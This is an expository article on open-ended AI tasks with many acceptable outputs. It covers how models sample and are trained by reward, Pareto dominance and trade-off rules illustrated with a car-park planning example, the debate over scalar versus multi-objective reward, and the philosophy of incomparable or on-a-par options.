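# Open-ended AI tasks with many acceptable outputs

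## Requests without a unique correct response

People ask AI systems for many things that have no single right answer. If someone asks a language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to text) how many divisors 196 has, the only correct reply is nine. If they ask for a short poem about the sea, a design for a chair, or a plan for a disused car park in a town centre, many different replies would be acceptable. The system still gives only one, and which one it gives depends partly on how developers graded earlier replies, often with a kind of grade that suits the question about 196 much better than the poem.

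The poem request fixes the subject and, loosely, the length, but leaves open the rhyme, mood, speaker and choice of sea. The chair has to hold a sitting person, but nobody has said whether it is for a kitchen or a waiting room. Even once that is settled, a lighter chair may be weaker or more expensive. The car park could become flats, a market, a garden or a better car park. Shopkeepers and next-door residents will probably want different things from it, and people who had no part in the request will have to live with the result. Even the arithmetic question allows some variation, since a reply can reach nine by listing the divisors or by working from the prime factors.

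A request like the last three is an *underdetermined task*, meaning that its wording, the facts and the agreed standards leave more than one acceptable output. The *acceptable set* is all the outputs that meet the request's minimum standards. For the sea poem, it contains every short text that is recognisably a poem, is about the sea and is at least competent. A *desideratum* (plural *desiderata*) is a quality wanted in the output, such as brevity, accuracy or low cost. Underdetermined tasks are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) counted 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones in a filtered set of real chatbot conversations.

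### Why more than one output is acceptable

The simplest reason a request has no unique correct response is that the requester has not said what they want. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from task descriptions in a controlled way, distinguishes gaps in the goal, the constraints, the inputs and the context. The categories come from a study of 33 tasks on which AI agents, models that carry out work in many steps, had failed or diverged from one another. When a task did not describe the expected output, agents produced work that was correct on some reading of the task but was not what the user needed. The chair request has all four kinds of gap if the buyer leaves out what the chair is for, what it may cost, how high the table is, and that they move house every year.

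When a request is incomplete, asking the requester may supply the missing details. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with vague instructions, pairs a complete and an incomplete version of each task and marks both against the same intended task. This is fair when an intended task exists. But someone who asks for a chair may have no particular chair in mind, and questions will then draw out preferences they form on the spot, or none.

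Desiderata can still conflict after any amount of interviewing. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found AI research, described a case similar to the car park in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). He recalled a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in the 1930s, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The two heads appeared to agree on the objectives and did not seem to be fighting over territory, yet they quarrelled continually over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. One saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children played together with adult help.

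Simon attributed much of the difficulty to missing knowledge, because neither official could measure what another dollar would buy on either side. But even with complete measurements, one budget would have provided more greenery and the other more supervised play, and somebody would still have had to weigh the two. This kind of conflict remains when the only options left are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

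A request can be complete and consistent yet have many acceptable responses, because its standards don't rank them. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish prompts that lack a crucial constraint ("Recommend me a good book") from well-specified prompts that still have a vast number of valid answers ("Write a poem about AI"). They also give the example of a request to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This request is about as exact as a request can be, but mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, all equally valid. A teacher may prefer the shortest or most instructive proof, but the request didn't ask for either quality.

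One request can have all of these gaps. A council that asks for a car park plan may forget to state its budget, may want both housing and quiet, and may end up with two layouts of the same housing and no standard for choosing between them. Asking the council settles the budget, and somebody has to weigh the housing against the quiet, but more questions and more weighing may not help the council choose between the two layouts.

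### What still counts as failure

A request with many acceptable responses can still be answered badly. If a user asks for a short poem about the sea, a poem fails if it runs to ninety lines or is about mountains, and it can also fail by being a string of stock phrases. An attractive plan for a car park may rely on an invented traffic count or on half the real building cost. A chair design fails if the chair collapses.

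The blogger andreiski, in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, blames the "anything goes" reading on the word "subjective", which suggests that a question has only opinions for answers and so isn't worth thinking hard about. The essay's counterexample is a pair of arguments for free will. One is that we feel we are the authors of our actions, and that this feeling is undeniable. The other is that physical causes may determine every action, but the freedom people care about is the ability to act on their own reasons without compulsion. Both arguments reach the same conclusion, and andreiski expects most readers to find the second better because it addresses the worry that physical causes determine our actions. The essay cites no survey to support this, but the expectation is plausible, and a few cases like it are enough to show that standards can apply where answers differ, though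 not that they will rank every pair of answers.

It is harder to say where the acceptable set ends. Kirsten and colleagues assume that some outside judge can tell valid answers from invalid ones and take no position on how. This assumption causes little trouble for proofs, but two competent editors will disagree about which poems are acceptable. The size of the set is also uncertain, since somebody must decide which outputs count as different. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators whether pairs of responses differed in a way that would matter to a user. The annotators' labels matched 99 percent of the time for questions with one correct answer and 74 percent of the time for creative writing. These figures are rough because there were only 15 pairs for each type of task, but one would expect less agreement on creative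 writing.

### Planning and design problems before AI

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that answers to planning problems are good or bad rather than true or false. In their view, a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good against which to check a policy, and it makes no sense to speak of an optimal solution until someone has imposed "severe qualifications". For example, a planner told to maximise rent per square metre could find an optimal plan for a car park, but whoever chose rent as the criterion would have made most of the decision. The argument relies on disagreement between groups of people, so it applies better to a car park than to a poem, since a single reader with no conflicting preferences can like two poems equally.

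In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has, among other things, a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Designing a house starts with neither. The client mentions some rooms and a budget, but even a long conversation with the architect leaves the goals quite incomplete. The architect divides the job into parts such as structure and utilities, and then divides utilities into smaller tasks, such as designing a heating system that holds 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. That last task is close to ordinary engineering. Simon describes the problem as "well structured in the small" but ill structured in the large, and he concludes that machines would need no new kind of method to deal with such problems.

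Simon may have been right about method, but decomposing a problem does not remove the need to choose, as his own examples show. In an account he quotes of how the British navy designed a battleship, each group of specialists had a fairly definite job, in guns, engines or armour. When the drawings came together, the requirements overlapped and the ship could not have the best of everything, so the departments settled the compromises around a table. An architect's choice can be less visible. Simon observed that starting the design from the façade produces a different sort of house than starting from the floor plan, even though nobody may have decided on a style.

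Simon also described how people choose when they cannot find or define the best option. They form some idea of how good an option ought to be, search, and take the first one that is good enough. Simon called this *satisficing*. With experience, people raise their standard where good options are plentiful and lower it where they are scarce. Satisficing takes far less calculation than finding an optimum, and it always yields a member of the acceptable set, provided that the search finds one. The order of the search determines which member is chosen, so a town that looks at housing schemes first will tend to get housing.

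### Why "objective" and "subjective" mislead

Developers commonly sort tasks into objective ones, such as mathematics, and subjective ones, such as fiction. According to andreiski, if developers consider a task objective, they train on known answers and measure progress; if they consider it subjective, they try to reproduce the range of people's views or the individual user's tastes.

How many outputs are acceptable is a separate question from how far anyone can check them. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty right answers, and anyone can check each in an atlas. That request comes from a list of eight task types by Jain and colleagues, who treat the objective and the subjective as ends of a spectrum. In the middle are requests they class as partially verifiable, such as designing a room for comfort and minimal energy use. An engineer can calculate the energy use, but comfort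 depends more on who is in the room. At the subjective end, they class riddles and advice on Mother's Day gifts as non-verifiable. That label seems too strong even there, because anyone can check whether a riddle's answer fits its clues and whether a gift is within the budget.

Most open-ended tasks contain parts that have right and wrong answers. A plan can be right or wrong about the area of the car park, the cost of drainage and the limits set by planning law, and a grader can check these without judging whether to build flats or a market. Architecture has such parts too. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which, as Simon remarked, he can hardly have intended. Supposedly objective fields also involve judgement, since mathematicians have to decide which of the endless true statements are worth proving.

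*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by the research organisation Ought, draws a useful distinction between closed and open-ended tasks. A closed task is easy to check for completion, such as winning a game of Go or persuading Bob to buy a book. In an open-ended task, part of the work is working out what success means, as in designing a great board game or finding a book that will help Bob. The danger is that people substitute a closed task for an open-ended one because it is convenient. Ought gives the example of a news feed whose operator optimises it for time spent on the page because nobody can measure whether that time was worthwhile.

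### How a model arrives at one output

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a program adds one to the text by drawing at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Suppose a poem about the sea begins with "The", and the model gives "tide" a probability of 30%, "harbour" 10% and "kettle" almost zero. Most runs won't draw "harbour", but a run that does is likely to mention boats soon after, because later probabilities depend on all the text so far. For the question about 196, a good model puts nearly all the probability on replies that give nine as the answer, however they are worded.

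Because models sample their replies, the same request can produce a different text each time. Jiang and colleagues sent each of 100 open-ended requests to each model 50 times to see how much the replies varied. In ordinary sampling, the system never lists all the acceptable replies to compare them. Many current models write working notes before they answer, and may draft and reject versions there, but they produce the notes by the same kind of sampling.

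Close agreement among samples is weak evidence that a request has only one correct answer. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short programming exercises with incomplete descriptions. For between 50.3 and 73.0 percent of the exercises, depending on the model and the version of the exercises, all ten sampled programs behaved identically. The model followed one reading of an ambiguous description each time, and nothing in its output showed that other readings were possible.

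The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of existing text. They then usually add a stage in which the model samples several outputs for each request. A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, grades each output, and a fixed rule converts the grade into a number, the *reward*. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make outputs like the highly rewarded ones more probable and outputs like the others less probable. It repeats this over many requests.

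A few lines of code can grade the question about the divisors of 196 by checking for a nine and returning one or zero. For the poem, a person might read two samples and pick the better one. Ought describes this kind of arrangement, in which a judge's choice between two answers supplies the reward. In either case, the training program receives only the number, with no record of whether the judge chose the rhymed poem because rhyme suited the request or because that judge likes rhyme. If enough judges prefer rhyme, it becomes more probable for everyone who asks for a poem, including people who would have been just as happy without it.

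## Narrowing the options and weighing what remains

Suppose the council with the disused car park has four plans, all legal and within budget, and can build only one. It cares about homes and green space, and a planner has scored each plan on both. Plan A gets 9 points for homes and 2 for green space, written (9, 2). Plan B, a park with a few houses along one edge, gets (2, 9). Plan C gets (5, 5) and plan D gets (4, 4). The scores are invented, but they show where a choice among acceptable outputs needs a value judgement and where it doesn't.

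### Removing dominated options

C has more homes than D and more green space too, so a council that wants more of both has no reason to build D. Saying so requires no opinion about how much grass a home is worth. Economists and engineers call this relation *dominance*. Write *z*ᵢ(*x*) for the score of option *x* on desideratum *i*, with higher scores better. Then *x* dominates *y* if

*z*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *z*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i*, and *z*ⱼ(*x*) > *z*ⱼ(*y*) for at least one *j*.

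The Pareto-optimal options are those that no available option dominates, and together they form the *Pareto front*. A has the most homes and B the most green space, so nothing dominates either. C has more green space than A and more homes than B, so neither dominates it, and only D is eliminated.

Dominance depends only on the order of the scores within each desideratum. If the planner had marked homes out of a thousand, C would still dominate D. This makes removing dominated options the least contentious step in the choice, but the result still depends on what the council decided to count. Suppose D keeps a row of old plane trees that C would cut down. Once the council adds the trees to its list, C no longer dominates D. If it counts only homes, A dominates everything else. Longer lists tend to leave more options on the front. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide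 to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, mention an analysis with about seventeen objectives for buying a single tank, and one tank will rarely be at least as good as another on all seventeen.

People may also discover what they care about only when they see results. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic-control system that treats pollution as one objective until somebody sees high levels around a school on a map. The designers then split pollution into two objectives, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places, which can change the set of Pareto-optimal options.

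An option can be acceptable without being Pareto-optimal. D is dominated, but a council that satisfices with a minimum of 4 points on both counts may well build it. Some Pareto-optimal options, on the other hand, are not serious contenders. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are Pareto-optimal if cake counts for anything, yet nobody would hesitate between them. The front doesn't show how much anyone cares about each objective, because a program can compute it without that information.

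### Weighted sums

A *trade-off rule* is any rule that picks among Pareto-optimal options. The most familiar is the weighted sum: multiply each score by a weight, add the results and take the option with the highest total. If homes have weight *w*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and green space has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

- A: 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*
- B: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*
- C: 5*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5
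- D: 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

A and B tie at *w* = 0.5, where 2 + 7*w* and 9 − 7*w* both equal 5.5. A wins at higher weights and B at lower ones. Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes the winner from a park to a block of flats, and few councillors could say which of those two weights matched their priorities.

| Plan | Homes | Green space | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.6 | Lower of the two scores |
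|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

D never wins. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* has a short proof that no dominated option can win if every weight is positive. For any dominated option, some other option scores at least as well on every desideratum and better on at least one, so that other option's total is higher. But if the council gave green space a weight of zero, a plan at (9, 1) would tie with A even though A dominates it.

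C never wins either, even though nothing dominates it. A beats C whenever *w* is above 3/7, and B beats C whenever *w* is below 4/7. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two plans beats C at every weight. If a council gives homes and green space equal weight, the two lopsided plans tie for first and the balanced one comes third.

The meaning of "equal weight" also depends on the scales used for scoring. If a second planner scored the same four plans but gave half as many points for green space, the scores would be A (9, 1), B (2, 4.5), C (5, 2.5) and D (4, 2). C would still dominate D. At equal weights, however, A would total 5, C 3.75 and B 3.25, so A would win outright. To restore the tie, the council would have to put a third of the weight on homes and two thirds on green space. A weight sets how many points on one scale make up for a point on another, so it means little to anyone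 who doesn't know the scales.

In practice, people find weights hard to interpret because scales, units and non-linear trade-offs all affect the outcome, as Ceyhan (2026) observes in *ParetoChat*, which describes a tool for business users at a food-delivery company. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about power production, where doubling the reward for output does not necessarily double the output.

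People can easily set weights without thinking of them as values. According to Wang, the planning software in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-keeping and energy use, and follows the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably. The tuned weights also determine how the car spreads risk among road users, though nobody claims they are a defensible judgement about how to do that. A grader who allots up to six points for a report's accuracy and two for its style has set weights in the same way.

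### Why no weight selects plan C

The plans can be plotted as points on a graph, with homes on the horizontal axis and green space on the vertical axis. For any weight, all the points with the same total lie on a straight line, and the weight sets the slope. The winner is the last plan the line touches as it slides outwards without tilting. The line through A and B contains every point whose two scores add up to 11. C's scores add up to 10, so C lies slightly inside that line, and whatever the slope, the moving line passes C before it reaches at least one of A and B. Mathematicians call a front with this kind of dent *non-convex*.

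Had C scored (6, 6), it would have been outside the line between A and B, and any weight between 3/7 and 4/7 would have selected it. At (5.5, 5.5), it would have tied with A and B at equal weights and lost at every other weight. A compromise plan can therefore win a weighted sum only if it is good enough to reach the straight line between the extremes. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through an entirely straight front and finds that equal weights leave every point on it tied. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that if the attainable scores, together with all the worse ones, form a shape with no dents, then every Pareto-optimal option comes top under some set of weights. Without that condition, some Pareto-optimal options may not come top under any weights.

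A weighted sum can miss many of the possible compromises. *SURF* (2026) tested evenly spaced weights on two smooth curves that bend the wrong way for this method. The weighted sum found only the two endpoints of each curve, while another rule, described below, found 16 different points. Someone adjusting the weights on such a problem would see the result jump from one extreme to the other, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

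Perhaps C deserves to lose, though. If the council tosses a coin between A and B, the expected result is (5.5, 5.5), which beats C on both counts. This is a good argument only if the council cares about the average result rather than the single outcome. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about start times, the commuter can be late on some days provided the average journey is acceptable, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately.

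The same distinction applies to the car parks. An authority with a hundred of them could build A on half and B on the rest, and would get more homes and more green space overall than from a hundred copies of C. A council with only one car park would get either a block of flats or a park if it chose between A and B at random. Suppose it judges a plan by its weaker score. Averaging A and B on each measure first gives a weaker score of 5.5, which beats C's 5, but taking each plan's weaker score first gives an average of only 2. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines, and somebody who asks an AI system for one plan is in much the same position.

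### Rules that can select plan C

The simplest rule that selects C is to maximise the lower of the two scores, which is 5 for C, 4 for D and 2 for both A and B. Ignoring the higher score is itself a strong value judgement. The rule would rank C above a plan at (10, 4), which scores twice as high on homes and only one point lower on green space.

The weighted Chebyshev rule, named after a nineteenth-century Russian mathematician, generalises this idea. It starts from an *ideal point z\**, usually the best available score on each desideratum taken separately. Here that is (9, 9), which none of the plans achieves. For each option, one multiplies the shortfall on each desideratum by its weight and notes the largest result. The winner is the option for which that largest weighted shortfall is smallest. *Divide and Learn* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

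max over *i* of *w*ᵢ |*z*ᵢ(*x*) − *z*ᵢ\*|.

At equal weights of 0.5, A and B both get 3.5, D gets 2.5 and C gets 2, so C wins. C still wins for any weight on homes between 4/11 and 7/11 (roughly 0.36 to 0.64), while A wins above that range and B wins below it. Each of the three Pareto-optimal plans therefore wins under some weights, which was not possible with the weighted sum. The rule has a small flaw: it can fail to separate an option from one that dominates it. A plan at (5, 6) would tie with C at equal weights because both fall 4 points short on homes, and the council would need a further comparison to break the tie.

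The ideal point causes a subtler problem if it is calculated from the options. Suppose a developer submits a tower with a strip of lawn, at (14, 1), which moves the ideal point to (14, 9). With equal weights, the largest shortfalls are now 7 for A, 8 for the tower, 9 for C, 10 for D and 12 for B. The tower doesn't win, but its arrival changes the winner from C to A. The council can prevent this by fixing the ideal point before any plans come in, but then it has to decide where that point should be.

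Developers who train AI systems by reward have a further difficulty, because the ideal point is not readily available during training, according to *GraphAllocBench* (2026). Its experiments had to estimate one and update it along the way. The paper also reports that most methods for combining several rewards use weighted sums because they are simple. The extra work of using the Chebyshev rule may be unnecessary anyway. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the rule to improve harnesses, the programs that surround an AI model and supply it with tools and instructions. It notes that the rule's wider reach matters only when the objectives really conflict. In one of its experiments, a single harness was best on both objectives, so any sensible rule would have picked it.

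The council can also reach C by setting a minimum for every desideratum except one and maximizing the remaining one. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* describes this method alongside the weighted sum. If the council wants as many homes as possible with at least 5 points of green space, it gets C. With a minimum of 2 it gets A, and with a minimum of 6 it gets B. Most people find it easier to argue about a minimum than about a weight. But raising the minimum from 5 to 6 lowers the homes score by 3 points, which nobody could tell from the threshold alone.

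Changing the scale can also affect rules other than the weighted sum. If the planner divides the green-space scores by four, the lower scores become 0.5 for A, 2 for B and 1.25 for C, so B replaces C as the winner under the rule that compares lower scores. Multiplying the two scores avoids this problem. The products are 18 for A and B, 25 for C and 16 for D, and dividing every green-space score by the same number doesn't change their order. However, the order can depend on where the scale's zero is. If the planner gives every plan ten extra green-space points for the street trees already there, the products become 108 for A, 75 for C and 38 for B, so the winner is now A, the flats.

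### Choosing the rule before or after seeing the options

A council can publish its weights before it invites any plans. This makes it harder to favour a particular developer, since anyone who has already seen A and B can get either of them by choosing a weight of 0.51 or 0.49. But the council then commits itself without knowing what the weights will lead to.

Hayes and colleagues say that engineers who design rewards for AI systems usually choose some numbers, train the system, look at how it behaves and change the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They object that this tries only a few of the possible reward rules, more or less blindly, and that engineers must guess the preferences of whoever should be deciding, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. They cite two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly.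 The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of valuing speed against smoothness and found some controllers that were better than those in the first. Acceptable results can therefore fall some way short of what is available, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

The alternative is to compute the Pareto front first and let people choose from it. Wang describes a study of liver transplants by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of allocation policies on American registry data. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. For each policy, the researchers recorded outcomes including total deaths, transport distance and regional differences in access. They excluded the policies that others dominated and left policymakers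 to choose among the rest. Policymakers weigh fairness against deaths when they choose a policy, which then ranks the candidates for each liver automatically.

This works well if somebody can look through the front, as with the three car-park plans. But a front can contain infinitely many options, and finding them all may take more work than anyone is willing to do. Interactive methods avoid this by producing a few options at a time and using people's reactions to find the next ones. In a method called NIMBUS, which Ceyhan summarises, the user looks at one option and says which objectives should improve, which may get worse and which should stay the same. A councillor looking at A might ask for green space to rise to 5 and accept fewer homes, and the method would then search for something like C.

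ParetoChat puts a language model between the user and a method of this sort. The user asks for changes in ordinary words, the model turns the request into weights or targets, and separate software finds the best option under them. Ceyhan tested it with a second language model that played the decision-maker and answered according to a hidden scoring function. ParetoChat needed to evaluate fewer solutions than the older methods, but its results varied more in quality. In a trial with real delivery data, it sometimes mistranslated a request, so Ceyhan recommends letting users see and correct the settings.

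Ceyhan also points out that users can get only the options that the tool's built-in rules can select. If the software behind the chat uses only weighted sums, no wording of the request will produce plan C. The tool's designer has then made part of the choice before the conversation starts. The same would apply to a model trained to let users adjust its weights, if it can use them only in weighted sums.

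### Would a complete utility function settle it?

These difficulties may arise because people have only half stated their preferences. If the council said exactly how it ranks every combination of homes and green space, there would be a best plan, and no need for fronts and rules. Wang gives the standard result from economics behind this idea. It requires someone's preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options they either prefer one or are indifferent, and transitive, meaning that if they prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, they prefer *x* to *z*. If both conditions hold, a *utility function* can assign numbers to the options so that a better option always has a higher number. For four plans, it could give the worst a 1, the next a 2, and so on.

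The reply is correct, but it assumes the ranking that the council was trying to find. Hayes and colleagues define an undominated option as one that ranks first under at least one possible utility function. If we know only that higher scores increase utility, the undominated options are exactly the Pareto front. Knowing that the council has a complete utility function of this kind, but not which one, therefore leaves A, B and C and rules out only D, which dominance had already ruled out.

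A related dispute concerns the rewards used to train AI systems. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving to maximise reward, which is a single number, or *scalar*. In one of their examples, an agent gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might eventually learn to use tools, persuade people and found a company. They held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods that handle several objectives separately as solutions to special cases, which a general solution would cover.

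*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that lists of rewards are more general than single rewards, rather than the reverse. A single reward is a list with one item, so methods for lists also work for single rewards, but not the other way round. The paper also argues that no linear weighting selects options in the dents of a front, which is why weighted sums miss plan C. However, the lower of two scores is also a single number, and it does select C, so this objection counts against weighted sums more than against single numbers.

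The objection is stronger when reward arrives in stages and the agent adds it up as it goes. Suppose the builders finish 5 points of homes in the first year and 5 points of green space in the second. The lower score is 0 in each year, so the total is 0. But the finished site scores (5, 5), and its lower score is 5. Hayes and colleagues explain that many training methods rely on this kind of addition, so they cannot use a non-linear utility function directly. The difficulty largely disappears when a grader marks a finished poem or report once, because the grader can apply any rule to the whole.

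Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can represent a *lexicographic* ordering, in which, say, homes come first and green space only breaks ties. This is true if both scores can vary continuously, because every level of homes would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the different amounts of green space, and the line doesn't have room for that many stretches. But a scalar can represent the ordering for a short list, such as the four plans. Multiplying the homes score by 100 and adding the green-space score gives 902 for A, 505 for C, 404 for D and 209 for B, which is the required order.

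Their more practical objection is that a single number discards information that people later need. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot has learned only a total value, it can report only that swerving would have reduced that value by 3.451, which isn't useful to anyone. If it has kept the objectives separate, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then work out whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight, which are faults that need different repairs. This objection holds even where one number could represent the owner's preferences perfectly. In the car park example, A and B both total 5.5 at equal weights, so a council that received only the totals couldn't tell the flats from the park.

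Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward could be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, learn by imitation and develop some use of language, and that an agent might develop several internal drives from one external reward, much as animals did under natural selection. They don't claim that keeping objectives separate would make a superhuman system safe. They object partly because *Reward is enough* gives no guidance on which reward to use. Even if maximising some number would produce the behaviour we want, somebody still has to construct that number. The people who specify rewards disagree about ethics and change their minds, and the engineers usually have no special standing to decide for everyone else.

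In the *utility-based approach* that Hayes and colleagues recommend, the designer first gathers what is already known about the user's preferences, decides whether random choices between options are allowed, and works out which options could still be best. The designer then picks an algorithm to find those options and, if several remain, gives the user a way to select one. If homes and green space had fixed market prices, the utility function would probably be linear, and the user would not need to consider C. If the designer knows only that more of each is better, and the choice is for a single site, the user should see A, B and C. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to tasks with only one reward, where users may still differ over matters such as risk.

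This approach also ends with a utility function, or with a user whose choice serves the same purpose, so the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both can accept that something eventually ranks the options, and much of their remaining disagreement is about when that happens and who controls it. Once the council has supplied a complete utility function, software can calculate the best plan. But to write the function, the councillors have to decide whether they would give up 4 points of homes for 3 of green space, which is the choice between A and C that they wanted help with. Five councillors may write five different functions. A single councillor may be unable to write one at all, because she finds neither A nor B better but wouldn't call them equal. As Wang points out, no single score can represent her preferences in that case.

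## Choosing when neither option is better

Philosophers have a short argument that the councillor may be right to find neither the flats nor the park better, yet refuse to call them equal. Her position can seem confused, because if the plans are equally good she can toss a coin, and if they aren't, it seems one must be better. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not exactly equal. How a person, or an AI system acting for one, should deal with such options depends partly on why they can't be ranked.

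### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a language model has written two short poems about the sea, a rhymed one about a harbour at night and an unrhymed one about a storm. An editor reads both and judges that neither is better. She then replaces a flat adjective in the harbour poem with an exact one. This improves the harbour poem, but she still doesn't think it better than the storm poem. Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, sets out the reasoning for cases like this. Applied to the poems, it runs:

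1. The harbour poem is neither better nor worse than the storm poem.
2. The revised harbour poem is better than the original harbour poem.
3. The revised harbour poem is not better than the storm poem.
4. If the original harbour poem and the storm poem were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The revised harbour poem would then be better than the storm poem, which step 3 denies. So they are not equally good.

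The harbour poem is therefore neither better nor worse than the storm poem, nor equal to it. This follows only if "better" means the same thing throughout, rather than better worded in step 2 and better overall in step 3. The improvement also has to be real, so if the editor suspects that she imagined it, she can make a larger one. It must be large enough for her to notice but too small to make the harbour poem better than the storm poem.

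The same reasoning shows why the editor can't mark all three poems out of ten without misreporting at least one of her opinions. If she gives the two original poems the same score, she has to score the revised harbour poem above the storm poem, though she doesn't think it is better. If she gives them different scores, she ranks one above the other, though she thinks neither is better.

Chang traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people make such judgements. Whether the judgements are correct is harder to establish.

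### Why the ranking gives out

Perhaps the editor just doesn't know which poem is better. Someone who can't tell which of two parcels is heavier often still can't tell after sticking a stamp on one, even though both parcels have definite weights. Chang replies with a case in which the chooser's own judgment settles the matter. Someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie may find neither tastier, and may still feel that way after whipped cream has definitely improved the pie. It is hard to see what fact about their own enjoyment they have missed. For other choices, Chang argues that people need only practical certainty, the kind that lets someone go to work without turning back to check the kitchen lights.

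The dessert example is fairly convincing about one's own tastes. It doesn't help much when a model chooses for somebody else, because the model can't judge what they enjoy with the same authority. Much of its difficulty will simply be that it doesn't know what they like.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that some options cannot be compared at all. He called this *incommensurability*, which causes confusion because many writers use the word only for values with no common unit of measurement. The lack of a common unit doesn't prevent a ranking. The economist Amartya Sen remarks in *Reason and Justice* (2016) that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both in the same unit.

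Raz thought people could choose reasonably between options they can't compare. In his example, a pear and a banana are incomparable, and a person who wants the pear may reasonably take it, even though wanting something is not a reason that counts when comparing the fruit. Chang objects that if the want mattered from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it didn't, he has changed the question.

Chang's own view is that such options are comparable but *on a par*. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) adds this relation to better, worse and equal. Chang keeps the word "incomparable" for pairs with no relation at all. Two options are on a par when the difference between them has some size but favours neither. The harbour poem and the storm poem, for example, may be of roughly the same standard but have very different virtues. Parity also differs from equality, since both versions of the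 harbour poem can be on a par with the storm poem even though the revised one is better than the original.

Chang uses a chain of small steps to show that options like these are comparable. A storm poem so bad that the harbour poem is plainly better can be improved slightly, in one respect at a time, until it becomes the good storm poem. If no such step can turn a comparable pair into one that can't be compared, the final pair is comparable too. *Parity and comparability* objects that this principle may assume what Chang has to prove. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chain exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Elson compares it to the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, which leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

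John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks that vagueness explains the original cases as well. Suppose the editor cares about sound and imagery but has no exact view of how much each matters. A standard that gave sound 45 percent of the weight would rank the poems or make them tie, and so would one that gave it 55 percent. If nothing in her standard fixes the weight, it may be neither true nor false that the harbour poem is better. Step 1, the flat statement that it isn't better, is then too strong. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

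Chang argues that if hard choices were cases of vagueness, they would be too easy, because it would always be rational to settle them arbitrarily. A defender of the vagueness view can reject this, because some vague cases shouldn't be settled arbitrarily. The word "disabled" has a vague boundary, but few people would let an official decide a borderline case by tossing a coin when someone's pension depends on it.

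### Maximal options and picking

The editor can act sensibly before anyone settles this dispute. Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other available option, and *maximal* if no available option is better. The revised harbour poem and the storm poem are both maximal, but the original harbour poem isn't, because the revision is better. None of the three is optimal, so no poem can meet a request for the best one, but either maximal poem would meet a request for one that no other poem beats. By Sen's definitions, the Pareto-optimal plans for the car park were maximal under dominance but not necessarily optimal.

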